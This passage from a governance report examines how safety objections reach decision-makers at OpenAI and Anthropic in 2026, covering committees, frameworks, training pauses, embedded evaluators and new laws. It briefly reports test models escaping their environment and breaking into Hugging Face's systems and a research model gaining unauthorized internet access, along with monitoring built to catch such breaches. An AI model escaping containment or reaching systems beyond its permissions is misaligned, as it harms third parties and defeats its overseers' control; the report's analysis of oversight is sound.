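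This is one of the strongest formal protections at any company discussed so far, and some evidence suggests that it works. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. It had also caused delays by asking for more data before its final review. Kolter said nobody had pushed back.

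The two delays are far better evidence of influence than an organization chart. But Kolter didn't explain what the objections were or whether they came from safety staff. The lack of resistance may mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has never asked for a delay they had much reason to resist.

The committee also depends on other people's analysis, a problem it shares with NASA's safety offices. All its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff. Everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The restructuring agreements required a second nonprofit-only director by late October 2026, and OpenAI had not named one when the campaign published its report in September. It had appointed two new directors to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is a notable OpenAI customer.

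The escalation route therefore works only if the committee learns about the problem. The committee can then overrule the chief executive, but the cybersecurity specialist can't make sure it hears about her finding unless someone above her passes it on or she is willing to go around them.

### Where compliance enters

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second rulebook, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the requirements of new laws in California and the European Union. The company's legal function oversees updates to it. Google moved its reviewers into a compliance department, but OpenAI hasn't done the same with its safety staff.

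The document uses much of the vocabulary of enterprise risk management (ERM). Staff sort each risk into one of three tiers, estimate its probability and severity, and decide whether the "residual risk" left after safeguards is acceptable. If it isn't, OpenAI must add more safeguards before releasing the model. When staff accept a risk, they write down why, and what might later make that reasoning wrong. This last rule could have helped NASA, whose managers let waivers for the shuttle stand for ten years without a review.

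Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a watered-down version of the old one. In some ways it is:

- **Dangerous models in training.** Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt development of a model that reaches the highest danger level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The newer framework has no such rule.
- **Internal use.** The older framework covers models that only employees use. The newer one mostly covers models the public can use.
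- **The Safety Advisory Group.** Under the older framework, the group determines whether a model has crossed a threshold. In the newer one, its recommendations inform a decision "as available and appropriate".

The newer legal document is stricter in other ways. It counts a risk as severe if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident, while the Preparedness Framework's threshold is thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The legal document also covers large-scale manipulation of public opinion, which isn't one of the three areas the Preparedness Framework tracks.

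When it announced the newer framework, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. But the company can face legal penalties for breaking the newer framework, and Not For Private Gain expresses doubt about how firmly OpenAI will keep the promises that appear only in the older one.

The ethics staff interviewed at other companies found that a lawyer's warning influenced executives more than anything else. If the same is true at OpenAI, engineers now have a better argument against a public release. They still have to rely on a voluntary rule to stop a training run, and the most worrying events of 2026 took place during training.

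OpenAI's structure also gives it an unusual reason to be careful about folding safety into ERM. The restructuring agreements require the company's board to have an audit and risk committee, which is where a chief risk officer's reports would go in an ordinary company. At OpenAI, safety findings should go to the nonprofit's committee, which has a duty only to the mission. A merged risk report could easily reach the company's committee but not the nonprofit's.

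### Why did OpenAI pause training in August?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 7 OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking, the highest in its framework.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, cites both events as reasons for slowing down. For two weeks, the company had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on August 28. Many other experiments with Astra had to wait until staff could move them to more secure systems.

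This costly decision about training came months before anyone could have blocked a release. It fits Chen's argument that safety should shape models early, but there are at least three other explanations.

The incident itself is the most obvious explanation. A company whose models have just broken into another firm's systems will probably stop and check its security, no matter which department its safety team belongs to.

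Outside pressure also increased. Members of Congress had written to OpenAI demanding answers, 42 state attorneys general were already investigating it on other matters, and it was preparing to go public. Going public can encourage either speed or caution, since investors like fast growth but dislike disasters just before they buy. Pressure alone didn't make a pause inevitable, because Anthropic faced similar questions and had said a few days earlier that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

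Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had always said it would act if AI abilities advanced faster than safety. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if there had been no pause. If he is right, the staff had influence because OpenAI needed them, regardless of whom they reported to.

The Next Web notes that OpenAI hasn't said who made the decision to pause. Even if it had, a pause after a serious incident wouldn't show much about whether the merger weakened the safety staff. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer initially sees a 50% chance that it did, and that a weakened team would get a pause after such an incident 80% of the time and a strong one 95% of the time. Seeing the pause should lower the observer's estimate only to about 46%.

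A pause that nobody outside OpenAI was asking for would be more informative. If a weakened safety team could get such a pause 10% of the time and a strong team 40% of the time, seeing one should lower the estimated probability that the team was weakened from 50% to 20%.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, reports that employees had been trying out a model built for long tasks when it failed in ways the existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended their access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. Those steps must have taken a while, so the suspension probably came before the merger. The case is a good example of close contact with a model revealing a hazard, but it isn't evidence for the new reporting line.

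### Who has to prove what?

The August changes included a pause rule that may matter more than the merger. OpenAI expanded the software that monitors its models during training and testing. If the software detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

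Under OpenAI's rule, doubt leads to a pause, and the people who want to continue have to show that there is no problem. An engineer on call therefore doesn't have to persuade a vice president first. At NASA, by contrast, engineers had to show that Columbia was in danger before managers would get pictures of its wing.

The rule also gives engineers authority to stop a run, and that authority depends little on who sets their pay. It has weaknesses, though. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the rule as a call to pause immediately, while OpenAI's wording is that teams are "expected to" do so. Research staff help decide whether an alarm is false, even though it is their own run that would stop. If most alarms are false, people will dismiss them more quickly.

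OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers, which is a sign that the company takes it seriously. That computing power is also an obvious target for later budget cuts. A board could check whether the system still worked by asking each quarter how many alarms staff had dismissed, how long they took to dismiss them, and how many of those dismissals were wrong.

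### A second pause and the release of Astra

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

An incident also led to this pause, but it seems to have been much smaller than the one in July. Staff were apparently quicker to stop at a warning sign. The new rules and the memory of what had happened two months earlier may both have helped. Memories fade, as they did at NASA, so the same response in 2028 would be more impressive.

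During the pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI admitted that it couldn't yet match the rigor of those industries. By November it was also requiring a review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release.

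These reviews give safety staff several earlier chances to object, which is what Chen said he wanted. The reviews' value depends on who judges the documents. If the researchers who want to continue a run write its safety case and their own vice president approves it, the process will resemble NASA's four levels of launch review, which mostly passed the project engineers' conclusion upward.

The Astra model shows how much room for judgment OpenAI's written rules leave. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. The Preparedness Framework says to halt further development of such a model until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The 2025 version doesn't specify any, because OpenAI expected to add them before a model reached that threshold.

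OpenAI let some Astra training continue on its most secure systems, announced a list of protections, and has since released the model. The company can reasonably reply that it specified the safeguards in August and September, once it knew what it was dealing with, but Not For Private Gain objects that it improvised them when it needed them.

Both descriptions seem fair. The protections may be good ones, and standards written in 2025 might have missed the real dangers. But the rule allowed development to resume once OpenAI had specified a standard, and OpenAI decided both what the standard was and when the model met it. Silicon Valley Bank's managers got back within their limit on interest-rate risk by changing an assumption. OpenAI's rule would not have prevented a similar change, though there is no evidence that OpenAI made one.

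The April 2025 version of the framework was still in force in September 2026, though it calls for a review at least once a year. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework, and at the end of September it was still working on a framework for the new practices.

Safety objections delayed OpenAI's release of Astra and changed its conditions, but they did not stop it, and it isn't clear that anyone at OpenAI thought they should. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company says that pausing its most capable models hurt it competitively. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought the August pause was a positive sign. She argued that the point was for developers to give themselves enough time to meet a reasonable standard, whether by choice or because they had to. OpenAI has so far done this mostly by choice.

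### Three dismissals and a resignation

In the fall of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later they wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council. The letter, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, doesn't quote any formal grounds from the company, but it answers several allegations:

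- **A leak to the press.** The researchers deny telling The Information, a technology news site, about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They say the article damaged their own work.
- **Improper contact with outsiders.** Korbak dealt with outside investigators of the July incident, and Balesni worked on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable. Both say they acted within their jobs and the policies of the time. Balesni says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
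- **An executive's email.** Wang had been given access for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove it, opened a sensitive message by accident, and told the executive within minutes.
- **A memo meant for the board.** The researchers had heard rumors that they shared one. They say nobody at OpenAI raised it with them.

These accounts come from people who had just lost their jobs, and OpenAI may have evidence they don't mention. A company is entitled to dismiss employees who leak its secrets, including safety staff. If the allegations of leaking are true, the dismissals are weak evidence about whether OpenAI tolerates dissent.

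The reporting structure doesn't seem to explain the dismissals either. The researchers wrote that staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly until the week the researchers lost their jobs, more than two months after the merger. They also wrote that the company encouraged staff to draw on the expertise of independent safety organizations. If they are right, reporting to a research executive had not by itself silenced anyone.

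The case exposes a gap in the protections. Bank regulators want a board to approve the dismissal of a chief risk officer, but not of the officer's staff. The same rule at OpenAI would have covered Jain but not these three, who appealed to the board's committee only after they had gone.

They worry most about the colleagues who remain. Those who don't know why the three lost their jobs have to guess what is allowed, and many will guess cautiously. In the earlier worked example, an embedded team that reported half the hazards it saw changed the decision on 18% of all hazards. If fear cut the share it reported from 50% to 30%, that figure would fall to 10.8%, even with no change to the organization chart. OpenAI could limit the damage by publishing clear rules on working with outside organizations, as the researchers asked.

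David Robinson, who had also led safety work at OpenAI, was harsher about the company as a whole. He resigned over safety and told NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). This is hard to reconcile with the letter, whose writers were proud of the culture they had worked in. People in different parts of a large company can have very different experiences, and those who resign in protest are likely to have had the worse ones. Robinson's complaint seems to be more about leadership than reporting lines, though Andrew Hopkins, who thinks culture comes from structure, would say the two are hard to separate.

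### Assessors inside the building

On September 12, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge, Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On November 16, the company named four of them in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research studies whether models deceive their developers, and METR tests what models can do and how well companies monitor them. Transluce, a nonprofit, investigates model behavior, and Goodfire examines models' internal workings.

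In principle this combines closeness with independence, because the assessors work with OpenAI's models and data but OpenAI doesn't decide whether they get promoted. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model come too late, because recent incidents began much earlier in development. Chen's reason for the merger was similar, but Apollo concludes that outsiders should also be there from the start.

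Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce's staff can study a few models, including at least one that only OpenAI employees can use, and read the models' unedited reasoning. Transluce takes no payment. If it disagrees with OpenAI about access or what it may publish, it can go to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive its complete findings. These findings could partly make up for the committee's lack of staff by giving the directors at least one analysis that OpenAI's managers didn't write.

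OpenAI places substantial restrictions on Transluce. It approves the Transluce staff who take part, decides on requests for more access, and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information before publication. Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI employees use, although those are the models that caused the trouble in 2026.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). Under the publishing conditions quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

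Employees also can't easily approach the assessors in private. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that when Apollo is contacted by someone OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, it must tell the company before any substantial conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

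Outside pressure and competition with Anthropic explain the program better than the merger does. OpenAI's leadership is responsible for the gap between Altman's promise and the terms, since OpenAI chose how much to let the assessors see. Mowshowitz thinks the pilot is worth having but falls well short of what Altman promised. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work, because OpenAI's researchers will be the main readers of what it produces.

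The earlier arithmetic shows roughly how much the restrictions could matter. An embedded team with a separate reporting line lost its whole advantage if it saw only 56% of hazards instead of 90%. Nobody knows what share of hazards Apollo sees, but on December 4 EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to determine definitively whether OpenAI's models could act against people's intentions, or whether the safeguards would detect it.

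None of the terms Transluce lists would let it delay a training run or a release. It can report its findings to the committee, which has that power, and make most of them public. Transluce has also promised to publish which of its requests for access OpenAI refused.

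## Who can stop a release at other AI developers?

Anthropic is the closest comparison to OpenAI. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. The company had a safety team before it had a product. By the time it went public in November 2026, it had more than 5,000 employees, and several former employees told Nolan that it had sometimes struggled to keep its cautious culture as it grew.

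The table is based mainly on Anthropic's voluntary safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an outside body that can appoint most of the company's directors.

| Question | Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Whom does the head of safety report to? | The policy gives no reporting line for the RSO |
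| Who decides on a release? | The chief executive and the RSO |
| Who can overrule a safety objection? | The same two people, though in one situation the board and the trust must also approve |
| Who hears an appeal? | Several people can receive a report that someone broke the policy, but there is no separate appeal over how dangerous a model is |
| What public record shows an objection changing a decision? | Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but its policy log doesn't identify who argued for this |

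### From a test result to a release

If a tester at Anthropic finds that a new model could help a small team make a biological weapon, the company's experts put the finding in a draft Risk Report, the company's main assessment of its models' dangers. Other employees comment on the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They then send the report, their decision and the employees' comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

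The RSO's approval is part of the decision, so the RSO has more formal power than a risk officer who can only advise. The RSO also reviews major contracts and checks that the safety work gets enough resources. But the policy contains none of the protections that regulators recommend for a bank's chief risk officer. It doesn't prevent the RSO from also running research, and it doesn't require board approval to dismiss the RSO. It also has no rule for resolving disagreements between the RSO and the chief executive.

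The RSO proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, and receives reports of violations. The Columbia investigators criticized NASA for a similar overlap, in which one official held four safety roles.

Anthropic's policy is better than many risk registers at accounting for losses outside the company. Executives have to explain whether a model's benefits to the world justify its risks, so they can't consider only the harm a disaster would do to Anthropic. In some cases, however, they may count the company's ability to contribute to safety research and policy as a benefit. That ability depends partly on having leading models and plenty of money, so executives can end up counting commercial success as a public good.

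The board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report if a major role in the decision is played by executives' argument that the release adds little danger because competitors' models are already dangerous. Any developer in a race could use this excuse, so it is a sensible place for a veto. But executives can avoid the vote by arguing that the model is safe enough regardless of its competitors, and the RSO makes the judgment calls about how the policy applies.

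### Reporting a breach or a disagreement

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let employees report possible breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), which was little help to employees with a complaint about the RSO. In February 2026 the company added more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026).

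Employees can now take complaints to the RSO or to at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. If the complaint concerns the RSO, at least one recipient must be a director. Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect the person from retaliation and to update the board every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

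The tester may have no breach to report, though. If the executives read her finding, followed every step and released the model anyway, they kept to the policy. Her best chance of reaching the directors is probably through written comments on the draft, because the executives have to pass these on with the report. The board and the trust then have a record of dissent, but they normally receive it after the decision.

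Her colleagues may also have less information than before. Until July, everyone with regular clearance was supposed to get the complete Risk Report. Anthropic now promises it to at least 200 employees, a minimum that is less than 4% of the workforce, and gives the others a version with a few redactions. It argues that some details are too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. This is reasonable for details such as instructions that would help a weapon maker, but the redactions also mean that fewer people can notice when a report leaves something out.

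Some objections are too broad for any of these channels. A breach report, for example, can't do much for someone who thinks the company's whole strategy is wrong. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and warned that the company was behaving recklessly by continuing to develop advanced AI. He spoke to protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day the company listed its shares.

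### What changed in the 2026 policy

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July. These changes had the most bearing on safety objections:

| Date | Change | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause whatever its competitors do, and introduces Risk Reports | Employees lose a rule they could cite, but gain a regular document in which to record concerns |
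| April 2 | It makes clear that it may pause even when the policy doesn't require it | Small, since it already had that freedom |
| April 29 | The trust gains the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Trustees can get an analysis that management didn't write |
| July 8 | It narrows the guaranteed readership of the complete Risk Report | Fewer employees can check the report |

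The February change was the most important. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The company now argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace and the world may be less safe.

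That could be true, but the new policy gives a safety researcher more to prove. Under the old policy, she had to show that the protections were inadequate. Now Anthropic promises to delay a model capable of automating AI research in only two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, and its own protections are worse than theirs.

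A tester who knows her own company's model very well may know nothing about what is happening inside Google. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. People are most likely to disagree about a release when competitors are close behind and careless. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

Frequent revision also weakens Anthropic's policy, because employees can't rely much on a rule that may change soon after the company breaks it. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had missed some of the policy's requirements. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late. The next version lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic explained that rushing tests made them worse, which is plausible, and it deserves credit for disclosing such a small lapse.

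The chief executive and the RSO propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The trustees could therefore lose their vote on Risk Reports without agreeing to it.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before listing its shares, describes the trust as an independent body of trustees with no financial interest in the company. A special share lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors, currently four of seven.

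*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic's prospectus denies its trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. If they thought a release was reckless, they could advise against it and ask for an outside review. They could also replace directors, who could then replace the chief executive. The threat of removal might make an executive more careful over several years, but replacing people would be a slow way to stop an imminent release. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, can halt a release directly.

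The trust can also lose its majority on the board if one of its seats is vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, describes the board in early October, before the listing. One of the trust's four seats was vacant, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive broke ties. If the two groups had disagreed about a dangerous model then, the chief executive's side would have won. The trust could have avoided this by filling the seat.

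The trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. A fifth seat was empty in late October. None of the trustees is known mainly for studying AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

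The power to request outside reviews is therefore the most useful one the trust gained in 2026. NASA's safety staff couldn't run their own tests and had to rely on the engineers they were checking. The trustees can at least ask for a second opinion from reviewers with no financial interest in Anthropic. But the trustees have to suspect a problem before they know to ask, and their regular briefings come from the company.

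The trustees' independence from management is harder to judge. The founders helped select the first trustees, and the trust agreement isn't public. In August 2026 one trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his decisions as a trustee. But a trustee who hoped for an executive post would have a conflict of interest similar to that of the heads of risk at HBOS, who expected their next promotion to come from the business they were supposed to check. Anthropic could bar trustees from joining the company for a few years after they leave the trust.

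### What the founders' votes add

The seven founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, including the election of directors the trust doesn't choose. Public shareholders split the other 49.9%, so they can't outvote the founders on those matters.

Suppose Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, delays a model for three months because of a safety finding, and the share price falls by a third. At an ordinary company, angry investors could vote out the directors and demand a chief executive who would release models sooner. Anthropic's investors can only sell their shares. Investors who fear a disaster also can't vote Amodei down if he rejects the finding and releases the model. The founders' control therefore strengthens a safety objection only if the founders accept it.

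The founders can also keep this control after giving away most of their wealth. Each has pledged to donate 80% of their shares, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, calculates that they could give away 98% and still have a say over the controlling vote. The pledges should weaken their financial temptation to rush, though founders usually have other reasons to want their company to win.

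If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the special share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. A split among the founders over safety could leave the decision to investors, who have the most obvious interest in growth. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

In principle, the trust checks the founders' power, but Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees might be a good safeguard, since many joined because they worried about AI. But many probably also own shares that would lose value in a long pause.

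### Safety and ordinary risk on the same committee

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story about the prospectus. The committee's members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both joined the board through the trust rather than through the founders' votes.

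The committee's name covers both model safety and ordinary corporate risk, which OpenAI gives to separate committees. A combined committee can see connections, such as a safety failure that would also ruin the company. But it may have a lot of other business. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, and those alone could fill the agenda of two part-time directors. Risk committee chairs, most of them at banks, said regulatory matters took up more than half their meetings, and a newly listed AI company could easily have the same problem.

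The July policy gives this committee no role of its own. Risk Reports go to the whole board, usually after the executives have made their decision. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, found that the prospectus doesn't make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor he interviewed, hadn't seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board.

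Anthropic doesn't appear to have folded its model safety work into enterprise risk management. The closest thing in its policy documents is a nonbinding 2024 plan for an Executive Risk Council, which would oversee its security programs under an international information security standard. The council was meant to deal with threats such as model theft and had no stated role in deciding whether a model was safe to release.

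### Why did Anthropic restrict Mythos Preview?

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. The company gave selected organizations access so that they could secure their software. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

Safety staff would want a decision like this one. The company held back a valuable product for about two months, then released a similar one with more protection. It is unclear whether anyone's objection caused the delay. Neither of the two April entries in Anthropic's log of policy changes mentions Mythos Preview, so we can't learn from the log who proposed the restriction or whether anyone opposed it. A tester may have persuaded reluctant executives, or the executives may have wanted the restriction from the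 start. They could also have worried about lawsuits if customers used the model to attack someone.

Anthropic's written policy probably didn't force the decision. The July version has four danger thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for models that might sabotage the organizations relying on them, and one for automated research. None specifically covers hacking, whereas OpenAI's framework has a threshold for it. Anthropic's executives seem to have used the freedom to act that the company spelled out in its policy on April 2.

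That reflects well on the people in charge that month. But a tester who wants the same treatment for the next model that is good at hacking could cite only a precedent, and NASA's engineers found that precedents can also make the next exception easier. Anthropic could turn this precedent into a rule by adding a hacking threshold to the policy and stating what protections a model needs once it crosses that threshold.

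### Comparing what companies choose to publish

On paper, Meta's risk assessors had more power over a launch than Google's reviewers had or an Anthropic tester has now, at least until Meta automated many of their reviews. They dealt mostly with other kinds of harm, though, so their record is weak evidence of how Meta would handle a model that could help make a weapon. Meta's privacy reviews and Alphabet's compliance committee also have legal backing, whereas Anthropic can change its policy with its own board's approval.

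Ranking developers by the number of gaps in their published rules would be a mistake. Anthropic's lack of a rule for disagreements between the RSO and the chief executive is visible only because the company published the procedure in detail. A company that published a page of general principles would reveal far fewer gaps, even if its actual arrangements were worse. Ellen Aprill, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed because the law requires little public disclosure.

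Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety, because the company wanted to sound as normal as possible to investors. If he is right, someone who relied on the prospectus would underestimate how much weight a safety objection carries at Anthropic, even though a prospectus should be more reliable than a blog post because investors can sue over misleading statements in it.

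About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but the review doesn't assess whether its decisions were good. The company already collects better evidence through employees' written comments to executives on every Risk Report and quarterly updates to the board on reported breaches. Anthropic could publish how often executives changed a plan after reading those comments, and how often they went ahead despite a serious objection. If other developers did the same, outsiders could compare companies' decisions as well as how they are organized.

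## What do laws, codes and governance proposals require?

Anthropic can rewrite its safety policy with its board's approval, and OpenAI decides how to interpret its own framework. Outside rules now limit that freedom a little. The most relevant are the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. None of them requires a safety team to be in a particular part of the company. The European code comes closest by describing an arrangement in which an executive who doesn't run research or product development checks how the company manages its risks.

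| | EU code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary, but linked to binding duties in the AI Act | Law | Law |
| In force | AI Act duties since August 2, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Internal governance | Describes who should own, monitor and audit risks | The company publishes and follows its own practices | The company publishes and follows its own practices |
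| Anonymous reporting | Encourages reporting channels | Large developers must offer an anonymous channel | No rule |
| Retaliation | Lists its absence as a sign of a healthy culture | Bans it for some employees | No rule of its own |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, for breaching the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

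### The European code

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale harms to the public. The accompanying code of practice is voluntary, but ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as the default way to show compliance. As adopted in 2024, the act lets the European Commission fine developers from August 2026.

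The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), sets out an arrangement that counts as a suitable division of responsibility:

- **Oversight.** A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company manages systemic risk.
- **Ownership.** The executives who run research or product development own the risks, and give managers below them responsibility for particular areas or products.
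- **Support and monitoring.** Another executive, such as a CRO, supports and monitors that work, which includes conducting risk assessments. This person must not also be responsible for research or product development.
- **Assurance.** Someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board whether the whole process is adequate.

This is essentially the three lines model. OpenAI's vice president of research and safety couldn't fill the monitoring role because her job includes research, so the company would need another executive. But the rule covers only the executive, so testers could stay in the research division as long as someone outside it was responsible for the risk assessments. A company can also divide the work differently if it can show that its arrangement suits its risks, and the code makes allowances for smaller companies.

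Developers who sign the code must also make sure that the people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Such a rule would have helped NASA's safety offices, which couldn't afford to run their own tests. The code is vaguer about the independence of ordinary safety staff. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include "sufficient independence", suitable incentives, anonymous staff surveys and not punishing people who report risks to the authorities. A separate EU directive protects whistleblowers more firmly, and the AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of the act.

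Under the code, developers also commit to basing decisions to develop, release or use a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). The developer makes that judgment itself and must justify it in a report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, so the regulator may learn about a disputed release only when it happens. Still, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, thought the chapter went far beyond industry practice and could improve safety if enough developers adopted it.

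### California's SB 53

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies its main governance duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company reviews a model's risks before releasing the model or using it extensively internally. It must also describe the internal governance practices that make sure staff follow the framework, but the company chooses those practices.

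A company's own promises therefore become enforceable. If its framework requires the CRO to approve every release, the state attorney general can seek a penalty when executives ignore the CRO. A company that never gave the CRO a veto doesn't face this risk, so company lawyers have a reason to keep the framework vague about who can block a release.

The maximum penalty of $1 million is also small, at about 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that has just passed the revenue threshold. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Lawmakers also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to another analysis for the California Legislature.

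SB 53 does more for individual employees. Large developers must let them anonymously report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, and must update the person every month on the investigation. Developers must also share the reports and their responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone accused of wrongdoing in a report. An anonymous warning can therefore reach the board without the approval of the tester's manager, but if a launch is two weeks away, the board may not see the warning in time.

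The ban on retaliation also has some force. An employee who sues over a dismissal, for example, has to show that retaliation was probably a contributing factor. The company then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can also grant temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's actions would frighten other employees into silence.

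These whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Others have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Coverage doesn't depend on department, so moving a tester from research to a risk function wouldn't remove her protection. But if a company dissolved its safety team and told every engineer to think about safety, it might be unclear who was covered. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the bill, so it doesn't protect outside testers who work on a company's models as contractors.

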